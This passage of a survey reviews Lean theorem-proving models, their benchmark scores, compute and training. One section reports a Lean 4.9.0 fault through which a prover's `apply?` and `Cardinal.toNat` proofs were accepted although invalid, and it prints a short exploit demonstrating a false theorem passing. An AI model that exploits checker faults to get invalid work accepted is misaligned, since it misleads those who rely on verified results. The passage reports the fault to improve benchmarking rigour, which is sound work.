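The 1992 IMO problem whose sketch contained one trivial restatement also shows what the prose contributes. The task is to show that if integers 1 < p < q < r are such that (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1, then (p, q, r) is (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15).

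The model's prose writes pqr − 1 = k(p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) for a positive integer k. Since p, q and r are at least 2, 3 and 4,

k < pqr / ((p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1)) ≤ 2 · 3/2 · 4/3 = 4.

So k is 1, 2 or 3. When k = 2 and p = 3, the equation becomes (q − 4)(r − 4) = 11, which gives q = 5 and r = 15. When k = 3 and p = 2, it becomes (q − 3)(r − 3) = 5, which gives q = 4 and r = 8. The other cases have no solutions.

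The prose contains mistakes. For k = 3 and p = 2, it starts from the wrong equation and finds no solution, then flags the error. For k = 3 and p = 3, it gives (3q − 6)(4r − 8) = −47 instead of 20. The conclusion that this case has no solution is still right, because the product is at least 72.

The Lean proof, which takes up about ten pages of the paper, uses the bound on k, the three cases and both factorizations. For k = 3 and p ≥ 3, it derives a contradiction with `nlinarith` instead of using the wrong equation. The sketch between the prose and the proof contained almost none of these ideas, so the model must have taken them from its prose or worked them out again while writing Lean.

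### With and without a chain of thought

A user can prompt DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to reason first or to write Lean directly. Ren and colleagues tested both modes of the 671B model on the miniF2F test set.

| Attempts per problem | With chain of thought | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| 32 | 82.4% | 73.8% |
| 1,024 | 86.6% | 76.7% |
| 8,192 | 88.9% | 78.3% |

On PutnamBench, with 1,024 attempts, the model proved 49 problems with reasoning and 16 without.

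Reasoning also makes the outputs much longer. On miniF2F, an attempt averages 6,752 tokens with reasoning and 762 without, so each attempt with reasoning takes more computation. But the model still solves more problems with reasoning, even when it uses fewer tokens in total. With reasoning, it solves 82.4% of problems in 32 attempts each (about 216,000 tokens per problem). Without reasoning, it solves 76.7% in 1,024 attempts (about 780,000 tokens) and 78.3% in 8,192 attempts (about 6.2 million tokens).

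Reasoning may not be the best use of a small compute budget. With one attempt per problem, the two modes differ by 2.4 points, not much more than the variation that Ren and colleagues report between runs. The model could write about nine proofs directly with the compute it uses for one attempt with reasoning, and those nine attempts might well solve more problems. Reasoning helps most on problems that the direct mode almost never solves, even with many attempts.

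The two modes were also trained differently, and the token counts don't correct for this. The reasoning mode went through reinforcement learning, whereas the direct mode came from expert iteration, so some of the 10.6-point gap at 8,192 attempts may come from the extra training. But the direct mode tended to write short English comments, which amount to some informal reasoning, so the gap would understate the benefit of such reasoning. Ren and colleagues did not train a direct mode with the same reinforcement learning, so the size of each effect is unknown.

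### The 90.2% on the validation set

While producing the training data, V3 and the 7B prover had already solved 220 of the 244 validation problems in miniF2F, or 90.2%. Ren and colleagues see this as a sign that general-purpose models can contribute substantially to formal reasoning. This rate would be remarkable on new problems, since it exceeds the finished model's 88.9% on the test set.

But these were training problems. The pipeline returned to them repeatedly, split them into subgoals, and trained the prover on the proofs it found. The 90.2% includes every problem solved at any point in this process, so it measures how much of a fixed set V3's sketches and repeated training could solve together. When Ren and colleagues gave the finished 671B model 8,192 attempts at each of the remaining 24 problems, it solved two more.

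### Fifteen AIME problems

Ren and colleagues claim that the gap between formal and informal reasoning is narrowing, based on results from 15 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. DeepSeek-V3 answered eight of the 15 correctly, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which was given the correct answers, proved six of the 15.

Receiving the answer helps more on some problems than on others. One of the six that the prover solved asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numerals mean b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since

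9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 must divide 56. It is also greater than 16, so it is 28 or 56, and b is 21 or 49. The answer is 70, but a prover that knows this still has to find both bases and rule out all others. If a problem asks for a maximum, knowing its value is more useful, because the prover can aim directly at the right inequality.

The selection also favoured Lean, because Ren and colleagues left out geometry, combinatorics and counting problems, which are awkward to formalize. Fifteen problems are also too few for a precise comparison. If they were a random sample of similar problems, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 20% to 64% for the prover and about 30% to 75% for V3, so the results would be compatible with a large gap between the models or none.

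Showing that a gap is narrowing also requires a comparison over time. The paper's best comparison is with STP, an earlier 7B prover, which proved one of the 15 AIME problems with the same 512 attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved two without a chain of thought. The AIME results are therefore better evidence that formal provers had improved, and that reasoning helped them, than that they had almost caught up with models answering informally.

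### Thirteen extra problems and a fault in Lean

The 7B model unexpectedly did better on PutnamBench without a chain of thought, proving 23 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, compared with 11 when it reasoned first. The 671B model proved 16 without a chain of thought. Even with reasoning, the larger model had not solved 13 of the 23, so Ren and colleagues added those to its 49 for a total of 62. They attributed the additional proofs to a skill that the 7B model had discovered through reinforcement learning. It often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a Mathlib function that turns the size of a set into a natural number, whereas the 671B model did not.

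The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper includes two of the small model's proofs. One is for a 2005 competition problem about an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal. The task is to show that if the matrix contains an a × b block of 1s, then ab ≤ n. The model rewrites ab and n with `Cardinal.toNat` and leaves the inequality between them to the tactic `apply?`. The proof never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal, although the theorem is false without it.

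People use `apply?` while writing a proof to search the library for theorems that might help, then replace it with one of its suggestions. *LeanTree* (2025), which presents a proof-search tool, explains that an `apply?` left in a finished proof has the same effect as `sorry`. Lean should warn about it, but in version 4.9.0, which Ren and colleagues used, the warning could disappear.

Users worked out the cause in a forum thread titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2* within days of the release. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and `Cardinal.toNat` can leave a level unresolved. In Lean 4.9.0, `apply?` suppressed the error that this should have caused, as well as the warning about `sorry`. Lean then dropped the theorem without telling the user. A forum user called RexWang posted a short demonstration, which amounts to this:

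```lean
import Mathlib

theorem any_le_any (k n : ℕ) : k ≤ n := by
  calc
    k ≤ Cardinal.toNat n := by apply?
    _ = n := by simp
```

The theorem claims that every natural number is at most every other natural number, yet Lean 4.9.0 finishes without reporting an error.

The fault was in Lean's front end, the part that reads the user's code and prints messages. Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that the kernel never received the theorem to check, so it did not accept a false one. Running `#print axioms` would have revealed the problem, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist. DeepSeek's previous prover relied on Lean's messages instead, and Huajian Xin, who had worked on it, wrote in the thread that V2 should use the same method.

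Rute counted three invalid proofs: the two printed PutnamBench proofs and one for a miniF2F validation problem. More than a year later, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) still gives three as the minimum. The fault therefore accounts for at least two of the small model's PutnamBench proofs, and probably more. Thomas Zhu, who did much of the testing, strongly suspected that every proof in which the 7B model used `Cardinal.toNat` had the same error. The scores are consistent with this, since subtracting the 13 extra problems from the small model's 23 leaves ten, about the same as its score with reasoning. But the sources do not establish whether the other proofs are valid.

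The total of 62 is therefore unreliable, but the main results are much more reliable. Forum users found `apply?` in only one of the released miniF2F proofs, and that proof was not in the test set, so the 88.9% is unaffected. The 49 PutnamBench proofs came from the larger model, which did not use the suspicious function. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a PutnamBench leaderboard that lists 47 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a difference too small to change the comparison between the modes.

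The episode also shows a risk of using a proof checker to determine rewards during training. If the checker accepts an invalid proof, training makes similar proofs more likely. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends applying the strictest checks during reinforcement learning as well as in the final test.

### Kimina-Prover: reasoning written backwards

Kimina-Prover Preview appeared in the same month as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and also reasons in prose before writing Lean. It began as Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B. According to Ren and colleagues, its developers produced their first reasoning examples in the opposite order, by collecting finished formal proofs with informal versions and then using general-purpose models to write reasoning that could have led from one to the other.

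Developers who write the reasoning from a finished formal proof can use any proof they have, including proofs by people. DeepSeek's pipeline could use only theorems that V3 had split into pieces small enough for the 7B prover. But V3 wrote its reasoning before anyone had a proof, as the trained model would later have to do. Reasoning written from a finished proof may leave out the false starts that a model needs to learn to recover from.

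The scores don't show which order works better. With 32 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 82.4% of the miniF2F test set. Kimina-Prover Preview proved 68.9% with 32 attempts and 80.7% with 8,192. But DeepSeek's model has about nine times as many parameters, and a later Kimina-Prover of about the same size as the first reached 84.0% with 32 attempts.

### Goedel-Prover-V2: correcting failed proofs

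Goedel-Prover-V2, from the summer of 2025, has 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions, both built on Alibaba's later Qwen3 models. The 8B version proves 84.6% of the miniF2F test set with 32 attempts, more than the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model that has over 80 times as many parameters. Developers have since used Goedel-Prover-V2 and similar provers in larger systems such as Hilbert and Prover Agent, where a general-purpose model directs the work.

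Goedel-Prover-V2's main addition is self-correction. When Lean rejects a proof, the model revises it using Lean's error messages. With 32 attempts per problem, self-correction raises the 32B model's score on miniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4% and the number of PutnamBench problems it solves from 43 to 57. With 184 attempts, it solves 86 PutnamBench problems.

Each corrected attempt can include three rounds of writing, so 32 attempts with correction use far more computation than 32 without. Leang and colleagues argue that the same computation might be better used on new attempts. A model that corrects a proof may keep an early logical mistake and repair only its consequences.

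They tested this by comparing Goedel-Prover-V2 with their own Pythagoras-Prover. For each token it writes, a language model looks back at all the text before it. If the model starts with m tokens of input and writes a tokens, the number of these look-backs is about

ma + a(a + 1)/2.

Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 problems with 184 attempts of three rounds each, which total about 195 billion by this measure. Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 with 1,024 fresh attempts, which total about 185 billion.

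The measure favours fresh starts because it penalises long inputs and leaves out the rest of the work a model does for each token. Self-correction took fewer tokens: Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote about 11.7 million per problem with it, while Pythagoras-Prover wrote about 19.2 million using fresh starts. The two models were also trained differently. A fair test would use one model, trained for both methods, with the same number of proofs.

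### OProver: training the model to use Lean's feedback

*OProver* (David Ma, Kaijing Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. In each round, OProver receives the theorem, several proofs of similar theorems from a database, its latest failed proof and Lean's error messages. It does not see its older attempts, which keeps the input short. Earlier provers often received such inputs only after training, but OProver also trains on them.

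Its training began with 65 billion tokens of text, about 30% of it related to Lean and the rest code, mathematics and long reasoning. Ma and colleagues then had the model attempt theorems, trained it on its successful repairs and used reinforcement learning on the harder problems. They added the new proofs to the database and repeated the process. The 32B version's score on miniF2F rose from 84.7% after the first stage to 88.1% and then 93.3%.

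The table gives results with 32 attempts per problem, as Ma and colleagues report them. The row for Pythagoras-Prover comes from Leang and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | miniF2F test set | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (general-purpose) | 671B | 77.9% | 5.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 (general-purpose) | 1,000B | 76.6% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671B | 82.4% | 3.3% |
| Kimina-Prover | 72B | 83.4% | 4.0% |
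| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32B | 85.8% | 5.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with self-correction | 32B | 90.4% | 8.6% |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 32B | 89.8% | 7.1% |
| OProver | 8B | 91.8% | 9.0% |
| OProver | 32B | 93.3% | 11.3% |

Differences of two or three points mean little here. Ma and colleagues measured 85.8% for Goedel-Prover-V2 without self-correction, while Leang and colleagues list 88.1%. Attempts also aren't equivalent across rows, because one attempt by OProver can include many rounds.

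Removing Lean's feedback lowered the 32B model to 88.4% on miniF2F and 7.0% on PutnamBench. Removing the retrieved proofs as well lowered it to 87.9% and 5.9%. The two tools together account for almost half of its PutnamBench score. Some of that loss comes from writing fewer proofs, since without feedback the model writes only one per attempt.

To separate the two effects, Ma and colleagues fixed the total number of proofs and varied how many belonged to the same chain of corrections. On miniF2F, the longest chains tested, at 16 rounds, worked best except when the total number of proofs was small. On PutnamBench, with 256 proofs per problem, chains of eight rounds solved 11.3% of problems and chains of 16 solved 10.7%. When success is rare, starting more chains helps more than extending each one. So for a model trained to use feedback, correcting proofs works better than starting afresh,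 up to a point, though a correction takes somewhat more compute than a fresh proof because its input is longer.

LongCat-Flash-Prover, a specialised prover with 560 billion parameters, also does much better with tools. Ma and colleagues list its scores as 84.4% on miniF2F and 4.9% on PutnamBench without tools, and 90.2% and 10.4% with them.

### Pythagoras-Prover: smaller models and more data

Leang and colleagues tried to reach similar scores with less computation. Their Pythagoras-Prover is built on Qwen models and comes in versions with 4 and 32 billion parameters. It writes each proof from scratch, without correcting earlier attempts. The 32B version proves 93.0% of the miniF2F test set and 93 of 672 PutnamBench problems with 2,048 attempts. The 4B version proves 86.1% of miniF2F with 32 attempts, 3.7 percentage points more than the largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

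Leang and colleagues built their first training set by translating problems from informal collections into Lean and having Goedel-Prover-V2 prove many of them. This gave them about 800,000 examples whose proofs Lean had accepted. They trained on easy problems first and hard ones last. When the reasoning and proof together were too long for the model's training window, they kept only the proof. They then used reinforcement learning, but it brought only modest gains, which they attribute to the quality of the earlier training data.

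They then used a general-purpose Qwen model to write variations of the training theorems, such as generalisations and proposed lemmas, and had Pythagoras-Prover write one proof for each. To save time, they did not check these proofs with Lean before training on them. When they checked a random 2,000 afterwards, 87.8% were valid.

Leang and colleagues used the same kind of variation to test for memorization. They rewrote the miniF2F test problems and ran several provers on the new versions, and all of them did worse. The 4B Pythagoras-Prover lost 2.9 points and Goedel-Prover-V2 lost 4.5, which they take as a sign that their model depends less on the exact wording of the statements. But their 32B model lost 4.8 points, falling from 89.8% to 85.0%, slightly more than Goedel-Prover-V2. The test also favors Pythagoras-Prover, because its training included variations of the same types.

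Leang and colleagues tested their models with an early build of Lean 4.9.0, the version with the `apply?` fault. They required proofs to compile without errors and to contain no `sorry` or other unproved goals, but do not mention checking axioms. Nothing suggests that their models exploit the fault, though an axiom check would make their scores more reliable.

These models are still far behind the best systems on PutnamBench. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page claims that the company's prover had solved all 672 problems by August 2026, at an average of about six hours and $74 per problem. That is much more effort per problem than 32 attempts by a 32B model.

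### What the base model contributes

DeepSeek's paper does not test the dependence claim directly, because its result tables compare the prover with other provers but not with V3 writing Lean on its own. Comparing the two sizes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a partial substitute. The larger model comes from a far more capable general-purpose model than the smaller one does, and the smaller one learned from the larger one's proofs.

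On miniF2F with 8,192 attempts, the large model leads the small one by 6.9 points with reasoning and 3.3 points without it. The difference is larger on PutnamBench, where the large model proves 49 problems with reasoning and the small one proves 11. Without reasoning, the large model proves 16 and the small one about ten, excluding 13 doubtful proofs. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, the lead is 7.5 points with reasoning and 6.5 without. A better base model seems to help most when the prover can use it to reason informally, as the dependence claim predicts, although the two models differ in both size and earlier training.

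General-purpose models have also partly caught up with specialised provers. With the same 32 attempts, DeepSeek-V3.2, a later relative of the model behind DeepSeek-Prover-V2, proves 5.8% of PutnamBench, compared with 3.3% for the specialised prover. It still trails by 4.5 points on miniF2F and 10.1 on ProofNet. So newer general training has overtaken older formal training only on the hardest of these problems. If V3.2's training included many Lean proofs, part of this progress would come from formal training too.

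The small provers' results are harder to interpret. A 4B model from 2026 can beat a 671B model from 2025 partly because newer small models reason better, and partly because it learns from proofs that earlier provers wrote. Pythagoras-Prover learned from Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs, and OProver learned from proofs by open provers. Comparing only the base models would miss the effect of these proofs.

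For whole-proof provers, then, the dependence claim is right about the source of much of the reasoning but understates the value of formal training and tools. OProver, with 32 billion parameters, leads DeepSeek-V3.2 by 15.4 points on miniF2F and scores nearly twice as high on PutnamBench. Without feedback or retrieved proofs, it still leads by ten points on miniF2F, but on PutnamBench it scores 5.9% against DeepSeek-V3.2's 5.8%. Nearly all of its advantage on PutnamBench's harder problems therefore depends on feedback and retrieved proofs, which a general-purpose model could also use.

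## Seed-Prover and Seed-Prover 1.5: from lemmas to translated proofs

In the summer of 2025, before OProver appeared, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built a prover that also relied on Lean's feedback and stored proofs but used far more computing time per problem. *Seed-Prover* (Luoxin Chen, Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this first version, which looks for useful facts about a problem without first solving it in prose. Seed-Prover 1.5, which followed five months later, starts from a complete informal proof. ByteDance trained the second prover from the first, so comparing them is a better test of the dependence claim than comparing two rival systems with different base models.

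### Lemmas before the theorem

Like DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Seed-Prover writes complete proofs, but it states and proves its intermediate claims as separate lemmas before it starts on the theorem. In this style, the inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

lemma complete_square (a : ℝ) : 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 - 10 * a
    = 28 * (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 + 3 / 28 := by
  ring

lemma square_nonneg (a : ℝ) :
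    0 ≤ 28 * (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 + 3 / 28 := by
  positivity

theorem ten_a_le (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  linarith [complete_square a, square_nonneg a]
```

The mathematics is the same as in the version with two `have` claims. But a `have` claim exists only inside the proof of its theorem, whereas Lean can check a lemma on its own and a program can paste it into another attempt. If one attempt proves only the first lemma and a later one proves only the second, the two together prove the theorem, while a prover that starts afresh each time would have failed twice.

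For each hard problem, the system keeps a lemma pool, a database of the lemmas from every attempt with their proofs, difficulty and dependence on one another. The system can retrieve lemmas by name or statement, or select the hardest ones.

LooKeng, ByteDance's software for running Lean, uses Lean's internal record of a proof to stop tactics such as `apply?` from producing false successes, the kind of fault that invalidated some of DeepSeek's PutnamBench proofs. It can also negate a statement, so the prover can try to disprove it as well as prove it.

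Luoxin Chen and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning, basing the reward on whether Lean accepted its proof, with a penalty to discourage it from skipping the lemmas. They left out theorems that the model already proved more than a quarter of the time and generated easier variants of those that were too hard. They also varied the prompt at random, adding informal hints, full informal proofs, proved lemmas, failed attempts or Lean's error messages to the theorem. So even the first Seed-Prover was trained to work from informal proofs, although its method for hard problems doesn't require one.

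### Conjectures instead of a plan

People who can't see how to solve a competition problem often guess at facts that might be true. If the problem asks for all functions that satisfy an equation, they might ask whether such a function must be injective, monotonic or periodic. Seed-Prover has a proposer for this, which takes an unsolved problem, with or without some lemmas that the prover has already proved, and writes 10 to 50 conjectures at a time.

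The 2019 IMO problem that DSP+ solved from a draft shows how this could help. It asks for all functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The conjecture that f must be injective is false, and a prover can refute it with the zero function, which satisfies the equation but isn't injective. The conjecture that f(b + 1) − f(b) is the same for every b is true, and it leads to most of the solution. The proposer can generate both conjectures without predicting which will be useful.

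Luoxin Chen and colleagues contrast this with Draft, Sketch, and Prove, which in their view assumes the model can solve the whole problem before it starts to formalize. They claim that broad exploration lets Seed-Prover solve problems that the model could not solve directly in natural language.

This contrast is a little overstated, because Jiang and colleagues got many valid formal proofs from drafts with mistakes. Their method therefore doesn't strictly need a correct solution, but a draft does commit the later stages to one line of argument. DSP+ could not recover when its draft for the 1977 IMO problem assumed the hardest step, whereas Seed-Prover loses only the time it spends on a false conjecture.

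The claim about problems beyond the model's informal ability is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. A test would have the same model attempt the same problems in prose, then count those it solved only by exploring. Seed-Prover still reasons informally, since the proposer writes a chain of thought before its conjectures, but it works without a complete informal proof.

### Light, medium and heavy

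Seed-Prover has three settings, which differ in how much work it does on each problem.

In the light setting, the model writes a proof, then revises it 8 to 16 times using Lean's error messages and its own summaries of what went wrong. It makes 8 to 16 such attempts, so it writes 64 to 256 proofs in one or two hours. Many revisions only correct Lean syntax, but some change the whole approach. The light setting solved problem 2 of the 2022 IMO with at most 256 proofs, while the model needed 8,192 attempts without revision. However, this comparison covers only one problem, and each revision has a longer input to process.

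The medium setting adds an inner loop for lemmas that the main loop states but can't prove. The inner loop works on each lemma separately, with eight attempts of eight revisions each. If it proves at least one lemma, the main loop continues with the new result in its prompt. The finished proofs can exceed 1,000 lines.

In the heavy setting, the proposer first writes 5,000 conjectures by default. Seed-Prover tries to prove or refute each one in the light setting, adds the proved ones to the lemma pool, and proposes further conjectures based on them. At 64 to 256 proofs per conjecture, the first 5,000 alone could require 320,000 to 1.28 million proofs. After several days, the pool contains thousands of facts.

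The system then discards lemmas with short proofs and those that a language model judges irrelevant to the problem. Among the rest, it favours lemmas with low proof success rates, because Luoxin Chen and colleagues found that the lemmas the model rarely managed to prove were often crucial to the final proof. The system passes a few hundred of the best lemmas to the medium setting, which attempts the theorem itself.

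A problem's difficulty for people does not reliably predict which setting Seed-Prover needs to solve it. The Math Olympiad Hardness Scale, which rates problems for human contestants, puts problem 2 of the 2022 IMO (rated 15) as harder than problem 1 of the 2024 IMO (rated 5). Seed-Prover solved the 2022 problem in the light setting but needed the medium setting for the 2024 problem.

### The 2025 Olympiad

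ByteDance took part in the 2025 IMO by official invitation. ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's AI research group, reported a certified score of 30 out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal. The system earned full marks on problems 2 to 5, two points on problem 1 and none on problem 6.

| Problem | Subject | Method | Search time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics | Heavy | Four more days after the contest | 4,000 |
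| 2 | Geometry | Seed-Geometry | Two seconds | None |
| 3 | Number theory | Heavy | Three days | 2,000 |
| 4 | Number theory | Heavy | Three days | 4,000 |
| 5 | Combinatorics and algebra | Medium | Within one day | Not stated |
| 6 | – | Unsolved | – | – |

Seed-Prover had the right construction for problem 1 during the contest but finished the proof only after the 18 July deadline. The paper's abstract reports that it solved five of the six problems, including problem 1.

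ByteDance solved Problem 2 with Seed-Geometry, a separate system it built because Lean has too little support for olympiad geometry. Seed-Geometry describes diagrams in its own language of ruler-and-compass constructions. A program uses fixed rules to derive every fact it can from the diagram. If the desired conclusion isn't among them, a language model suggests an extra point or line and the program tries again. Luoxin Chen and colleagues generated more than 230 million geometry problems to train this model. The two seconds don't include the time people spent formulating the problem. ByteDance published the result as a PDF alongside the four Lean files.

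Human experts also translated the other problems into Lean. All four problems that Seed-Prover proved in Lean ask for an answer as well as a proof, so the experts needed an answer before they could state each theorem. Seed1.6-Thinking, a general-purpose ByteDance model, proposed the initial candidate answers. Informal reasoning therefore contributed to these proofs, even though Seed-Prover does not start from an informal solution.

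Informal provers did better in the same contest. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points, and that a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned all 42 a year later.

### Easy on paper, hard in Lean

Among formal provers, however, Seed-Prover was well ahead of its competitors. It proved 201 of the 657 PutnamBench problems in its light setting, and running the medium setting on the rest raised the total to 331. The best earlier result was 86. It also proved 121 of 155 past IMO problems, including 27 of the 44 that had appeared as problem 3 or 6, the positions for the hardest problems. Combinatorics remained a weakness, and it proved only 30 of the 100 problems in CombiBench.

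On miniF2F, Seed-Prover proved every validation problem and all but one of the 244 test problems. Some of those that gave it the most trouble were AMC problems that are fairly simple to solve on paper. One of them asks how many solutions the equation

tan(2x) = cos(x/2)

has between 0 and 2π. The graph of tan(2x) has five branches on this interval and rises along each of them, while cos(x/2) falls steadily from 1 to −1. The two graphs therefore cross exactly once on each branch, and the answer is 5. In Lean, a prover has to show that each branch contains a crossing, that no branch contains two, and that the set of all solutions has five elements. It also has to deal with the four points where tan(2x) is undefined on paper, because Lean assigns it the value 0 there.

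Another problem says that all roots of

z⁶ − 10z⁵ + Az⁴ + Bz³ + Cz² + Dz + 16

are positive integers, and asks for B. The six roots add up to 10 and their product is 16, so they must be 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Adding the products of all possible groups of three roots gives 88, so B is −88. These steps use Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. Luoxin Chen and colleagues name Vieta's formulas and the counting of roots as the main obstacles in these problems.

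Improving a model's general mathematical ability would not make these problems much easier for it to prove in Lean, since it can already solve them on paper. This is a small counterexample to the dependence claim, but it matters less on harder benchmarks, where finding the argument is also difficult.

### A prover that works one lemma at a time

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) made the prover agentic, meaning that it calls tools while it works. It can submit a single lemma to Lean, search Mathlib for theorems with a similar meaning, or run a Python program to test an idea numerically. Once Lean accepts a lemma, the system keeps it in memory so that the model doesn't have to write it again. One attempt may use up to 28 tool calls and about 64,000 tokens.

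They started with the first Seed-Prover and trained it on synthetic examples to use the tools. Then they applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a complete proof and −1 for a failure. The training theorems came from public collections and from mathematics textbooks that ByteDance had formalized, including volumes from the Graduate Texts in Mathematics series. They removed theorems that the model proved too easily and those it could not prove under any kind of prompt.

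Over more than 1,000 training steps, the success rate on these theorems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the model's average attempt fell from about 15 tool calls to 10 and from 28,000 tokens to 17,000. The model also searched Mathlib less often, even as its test results improved. Jiangjie Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned library theorems it previously had to look up.

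### From informal proof to Lean, repeatedly

The full system has three models. First, a natural-language prover, which ByteDance developed from its general-purpose model Doubao-Seed-1.6, writes an informal proof divided into lemmas. A sketch model then translates this proof into Lean, with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof. Finally, the agentic prover tries to prove or refute each lemma.

If the agentic prover refutes a lemma, the sketch model has to revise the sketch. If it can neither prove nor refute the lemma, the system treats that lemma as a new theorem, with its own informal proof, sketch and set of smaller lemmas. The process repeats until the agentic prover has proved every remaining lemma or the system reaches a depth limit, normally four levels. On PutnamBench, the system then ran a second search to the same depth, starting with all the lemmas it had proved in the first.

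This is essentially Draft, Sketch, and Prove with repeated decomposition, although the same team had presented its first prover as an alternative to that method. Jiangjie Chen and colleagues say they changed the design because language models had become much better at writing rigorous informal proofs. Their decision is modest evidence for the dependence claim, because progress in informal proving made it worthwhile to design a formal prover differently.

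The paper prints a sketch for a 1999 Putnam problem. The task is to show that a polynomial p that is never negative is a sum of squares of polynomials. Apart from the case where p is zero, the sketch reduces the problem to two main claims:

p = h²q, where q(x) > 0 for every real x

q = f₁² + f₂².

Together they give p = (hf₁)² + (hf₂)². The sketch has five lemmas in all. One covers the zero polynomial, and two others combine the main claims and put the result in the form the theorem requires. Much of the mathematical difficulty is in the second claim. It can be proved on paper by pairing each complex root of q with its conjugate, but the sketch contains no hint of this. If the agentic prover failed on that lemma, the natural-language prover would write a proof of it alone, and the sketch model would divide that proof into smaller steps.

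### How to reward a good sketch

Because Lean accepts sketches with false or useless lemmas, Jiangjie Chen and colleagues combined its verdict with two other measures in the reward for the sketch model:

R = 1 if N ≥ 3, S_FL ≥ 0 and S_NL ≥ 0.7

R = −1 otherwise.

N is the number of lemmas, S_FL is Lean's score for the sketch's structure, and S_NL is a language model's score for its quality. The penalty is the same whether a sketch falls short on one of these or on all three.

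Before the language model scores the sketch, the natural-language prover checks each lemma for counterexamples. If it judges any lemma false, the whole sketch fails. The team found that the natural-language prover could reject false lemmas with less compute than a formal prover, although a formal refutation would be more reliable. A formal prover would also often be inconclusive, since failing to prove a lemma doesn't show that it is false.

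The judge has to consider a lemma's meaning in Lean, which can differ from its meaning on paper. For example, Lean gives 1/0 the value 0, and in the natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. The team's prompt lists such conventions, but at least one is wrong. It gives the real logarithm as 0 for every negative number, whereas Mathlib uses the logarithm of the absolute value, so log(−2) equals log 2. A judge relying on the list could approve a false lemma or reject a true one. This can't lead to an invalid final proof, because the agentic prover still has to prove every lemma, but it can make the sketch model's reward wrong.

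A second prompt is for the quality score. It tells the judge to reject any sketch that hides the argument in a lemma with the same conclusion as the theorem, which was the flaw in DeepSeek's sketch for the 1992 IMO problem. The judge also rejects trivial lemmas and lemmas that depend on variables defined elsewhere. It gives the remaining sketches two marks out of 10, one for how well the lemmas divide up the problem and one for how useful they are, and combines them as

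(0.4 × division + 0.6 × usefulness) × (lemmas used ÷ valid lemmas proposed).

A sketch that gets 8 for both marks but uses only three of its four lemmas ends up with a 6. If the threshold of 0.7 means 7 out of 10, as seems likely, this sketch earns −1. The penalty is sensible because the agentic prover would otherwise spend time on a lemma the theorem doesn't need.

### From 331 to 359 to 580

The paper compares the old system first with the new agentic prover alone, then with the full workflow that includes it. FATE-H and FATE-X each contain 100 algebra problems, at roughly graduate and PhD-exam level respectively. An H20-day is one day of computing on a single Nvidia H20 processor. The compute figure for the agentic prover alone comes from ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper.

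| System | Compute per problem | PutnamBench (660) | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover, medium | 18 H20-days | 331 | 35 | 9 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, agentic prover alone | About 0.4 GPU-days | 359 | 57 | 10 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full workflow | 10 H20-days | 580 | 80 | 33 |

Without help from the natural-language prover or the sketch model, the agentic prover solved more problems than the old system did, with roughly a forty-fifth of the compute. Its formal training and tools had changed, but it began as the old Seed-Prover, so a better base model can't explain the gain. This is some of the best evidence against the dependence claim.

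The training also seems to matter apart from the tools. To track progress, Jiangjie Chen and colleagues tested successive versions of the model on 200 PutnamBench problems, and the results kept improving during reinforcement learning although the tools stayed the same. They then ran the best-performing version on all 660 problems. If they chose it by its results on the 200, which are part of the full set, the score of 359 is slightly inflated, but not by enough to explain the reduction in compute.

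The full workflow solved another 221 problems, but the informal proofs may not be the only reason. The workflow used about 25 times as much compute as the agentic prover alone, and the number of solved problems rose steadily each time the team multiplied the budget. Some solutions took more than two days of search. The workflow can also divide a lemma repeatedly, revise a sketch after a refutation and reuse earlier lemmas, all of which could help even if the plan didn't come from an informal proof.

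With more search, the first Seed-Prover solved 130 more PutnamBench problems at its medium setting than at its light setting, without any translated informal proofs. To measure what the informal proofs contributed in version 1.5, one would have to either give the agentic prover the same 10 H20-days or keep the workflow and use a weaker natural-language prover, but the paper reports neither experiment.

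Of the three benchmarks, FATE-X best fits the claim that the system depends on informal proofs. The agentic prover solved only one more FATE-X problem than the old system, while the full workflow more than tripled the score. Informal proofs may matter more when a problem depends on advanced theory, but the extra compute could again explain the gain. The agentic prover's score of 10 is still an improvement in efficiency, given how little compute it used.

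### Putnam 2025 and the Erdős problems

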